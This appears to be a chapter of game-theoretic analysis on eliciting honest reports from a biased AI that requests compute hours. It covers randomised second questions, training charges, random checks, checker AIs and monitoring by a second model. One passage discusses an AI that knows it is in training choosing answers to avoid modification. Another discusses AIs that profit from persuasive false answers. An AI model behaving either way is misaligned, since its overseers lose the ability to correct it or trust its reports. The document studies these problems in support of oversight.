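*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* finds that, without commitment, testing an AI helps the operator only if the AI has imperfect recall. In the two-question protocol, however, imperfect recall hurts him, because a model that can't remember a stop can't hold him to it.

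Conversations in which the sender has to randomise are even more exposed. In the artificial two-state game, the sender says "high" more often in one state than in the other. An operator could ask nine fresh copies the first question and take the majority answer, which would identify the state correctly about 95 per cent of the time. The computing protocol avoids this problem because the model has a definite best answer for every job except those exactly at a cut.

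An outside company could enforce the stop by running the model, keeping the job data to itself and refusing to continue afterwards. But a host that the operator and the model can both rely on to do this would make the two-question protocol largely unnecessary, because it could act as a mediator and match the protocol's result at a bias of 10 hours without a second question. If the host could also force the operator to book whatever the model requested, up to 90 hours, the operator's typical error would fall to 9.3 hours.

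### Whether the model knows the odds

The model's first answer depends on how likely it thinks a second question is. The operator can write in the prompt that the chance is 5/9, but he could write the same thing if he planned to ask every time. Even if outsiders can check the public random number, the model sees only what he shows it, so the draw is public in the theory's sense only if the model also has reason to trust it.

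Training the model on many exchanges with genuine draws could teach it the odds. A written explanation may not be enough, because the prompts in the language-model benchmark gave both payoff rules and the models still tended to report the state plus the bias.

### Choosing a number that nobody can predict or repeat

Programs usually generate random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. A fixed seed, which many programmers use to make results reproducible, would be a mistake here because a model that could read and run the code could compute the draw before giving its first answer. If the operator picks the seed after the first answer, he can try seeds until one produces a draw that continues the questioning, which takes fewer than two attempts on average.

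The joint lottery has a weakness when one party is a language model. In the version for people who can't speak at the same time, the owner commits to his number before the decorator names hers. An operator in the owner's role could run a copy of the model beforehand to see which number it names. If it names 7, he commits to 2, so that the sum is 9, the remainder is 0 and the talk goes on. To prevent this, the model would need randomness that the operator can't see or control, but whoever runs a model normally controls the randomness in its output.

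An outside number, such as a state lottery result, avoids both problems under the same conditions as for the owner. If one result is used for many jobs, the operator also needs to fix in advance how it applies to each. Otherwise he could match jobs to digits afterwards to get the most second questions.

### When training puts a price on answers

Talk is no longer cheap if training rewards some answers more than others.

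Bergemann and colleagues show how a reward can cancel a known bias, b. The operator deducts 2b points from the AI's reward for every unit by which it raises the action. They apply the deduction to actions that the AI takes itself, but the arithmetic is the same if it requests hours and the operator books them. With a bias of 10 hours, the deduction is 20 points an hour. The AI also loses points equal to the square of the miss, which is the gap between the hours booked and the hours it wants. Suppose a job needs 50 hours, so the AI would like 60. If it requests 51 instead of 50, its loss from the miss falls from 100 points to 81, a gain of 19, but the deduction rises by 20. If it requests 49, the deduction falls by 20 but the loss from the miss rises by 21. It therefore requests 50, which is the number the operator wants to book, so a single report leaves him with no error.

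The charge doesn't have to be exact, at least in theory. At 10 points an hour, there is an equilibrium in which the model requests twice what each job needs and the operator halves the number. Any fixed charge on larger claims allows a fully revealing report, if there is no limit on the numbers the model can use and the operator knows how to interpret them. An operator who can set such a charge should therefore do so and ask only once.

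Training also adds a motive missing from the computing example. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that an AI that knows it is in training may want to avoid modification. The model might then choose whichever answer seemed least likely to lead to retraining, regardless of what the job needed. The operator could remove this motive by keeping the exchanges out of training, provided the model believed him, but the model could not then learn the odds from experience.

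### Whether the model has the right preferences

The protocol assumes that the model has preferences about the booking and that these stay the same throughout. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which language models made fairly consistent choices, and larger models were more consistent. They also note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. The second prompt contains more text than the first, so the model's preferences may shift between the two questions.

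Even if the model's preferences are perfectly consistent, they may not be the kind that the 5/9 chance of a second question assumes. That figure requires a 20-hour miss to be four times as bad for the model as a 10-hour one. If it is only twice as bad, the gamble deters the model less, and the chance has to fall to 1/3 to keep its first answer honest. The operator's typical error then rises to 18.8 hours, worse than the 17.6 of a single report, and moving the first cut doesn't help. The single report is unaffected because it depends only on which of two bookings is nearer to the model's preferred one.

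The operator also needs a good estimate of the bias. Suppose the model's bias is 5 extra hours, but he has planned for 10. If he keeps his bookings as they are, his expected loss is 0.0258 on the scale used for the decorator. With a single report designed for a 5-hour bias, it would have been 0.0159. The difference is about twelve times what he could have gained from the draw, so measuring the bias helps him more than adding a second question.

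### Simpler options

| What the operator does, bias of 10 hours | Typical error | When it is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one report | 17.6 hours | He can't rule out asking again |
| Asks two questions with a draw | 17.3 hours | A stop is final, both know the odds and the bias, and he can neither bind himself nor check |
| Binds himself to book what the model requests, up to 90 hours | 9.3 hours | He can commit to the bookings |
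| Takes one report and charges for each hour | None | He controls the training rewards and knows the bias |
| Takes one report and checks some jobs | None, apart from the cost of checks | He can find out the true answer |
| Asks several copies | No better than one report | The model makes random mistakes |

These figures describe equilibrium play, so they don't apply to a model that reports the way the models in the benchmark do. The operator should simply ask such a model for a number.

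When he can check answers, he should wait until the model has reported and then pick jobs to check at random, as the owner did with his inspections. If he would otherwise book whatever the model requested, the model can gain at most 100 points by lying about one job. If he checks one job in ten, a penalty of 1,000 points for each lie he finds is enough to deter lying.

He also has to make sure that the checks happen. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study one AI that answers and another that decides whether to check, with training rewards for both. In equilibrium, the second AI checks with probability Ω/D. Ω is what the first AI gains from a persuasive wrong answer, and D is the difference between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a wrong one that the checker catches. If the operator doubles D, the checker checks half as often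 and the share of good answers stays the same. That share depends only on the checker's rewards:

(reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

If the checker gains 1 for catching a false answer, and loses 0.1 for each check and a further 0.2 for each false alarm, the first AI answers truthfully 75 per cent of the time, however harsh its penalty for being caught. A public draw that fixes the rate of checking in advance avoids this limit, because the checker no longer decides how often to check. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust both AIs' rewards during training. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, their method reduced false answers on programming problems by up to 52 per cent compared with the best alternatives they tested.

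Unlike the three tradespeople, copies of one model don't decide separately whether to lie. They share the same parameters, so whatever leads one to exaggerate is likely to lead them all to do so. Averaging their answers is more useful for reducing random mistakes. If each copy is typically off by 12 hours in either direction, independently of the others, the average of nine copies is typically off by 4. Averaging does not reduce a bias of 10 hours that all the copies share.

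Collina and colleagues' condition shows why models with different leanings are more useful than models with the same one. If one model prefers 10 hours too many and another 10 hours too few, the average of their losses is the operator's own loss plus a constant, so ε is zero. If both prefer 10 hours too many, every average of their losses has the same leaning. On the scale used for the decorator, ε is then 0.2, and the theorem guarantees only that the operator's loss will be within 0.4 of the ideal, even though he would lose just 0.083 if he asked neither model.

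Different prompts can create some variety within one model. Collina and colleagues wrote a prompt to stand in for a person's ethical views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgements on 1,000 scenarios. The best weighted average came much closer to the original prompt's judgements than any single rephrasing did. But the rephrasings were all meant to express the same views, so this doesn't show that different wording would cancel a leaning that all copies have from training.

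A second AI could also supervise the first. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that can see the first AI's bias but has a bias of its own. It chooses from a menu of charges, one for each bias that the first AI might have. The menu also allows two extreme actions, which the first AI would sometimes take if the monitor chose the wrong charge. The monitor dislikes these actions so much that it chooses the right charge. The human then gets the best possible outcome without knowing the monitor's bias, as long as he knows a limit on its size. In the computing example, with a limit of 10 hours, the extreme actions would have to be bookings of more than 156 hours and less than minus 56. A negative booking is impossible, so the operator couldn't use this menu as it stands.
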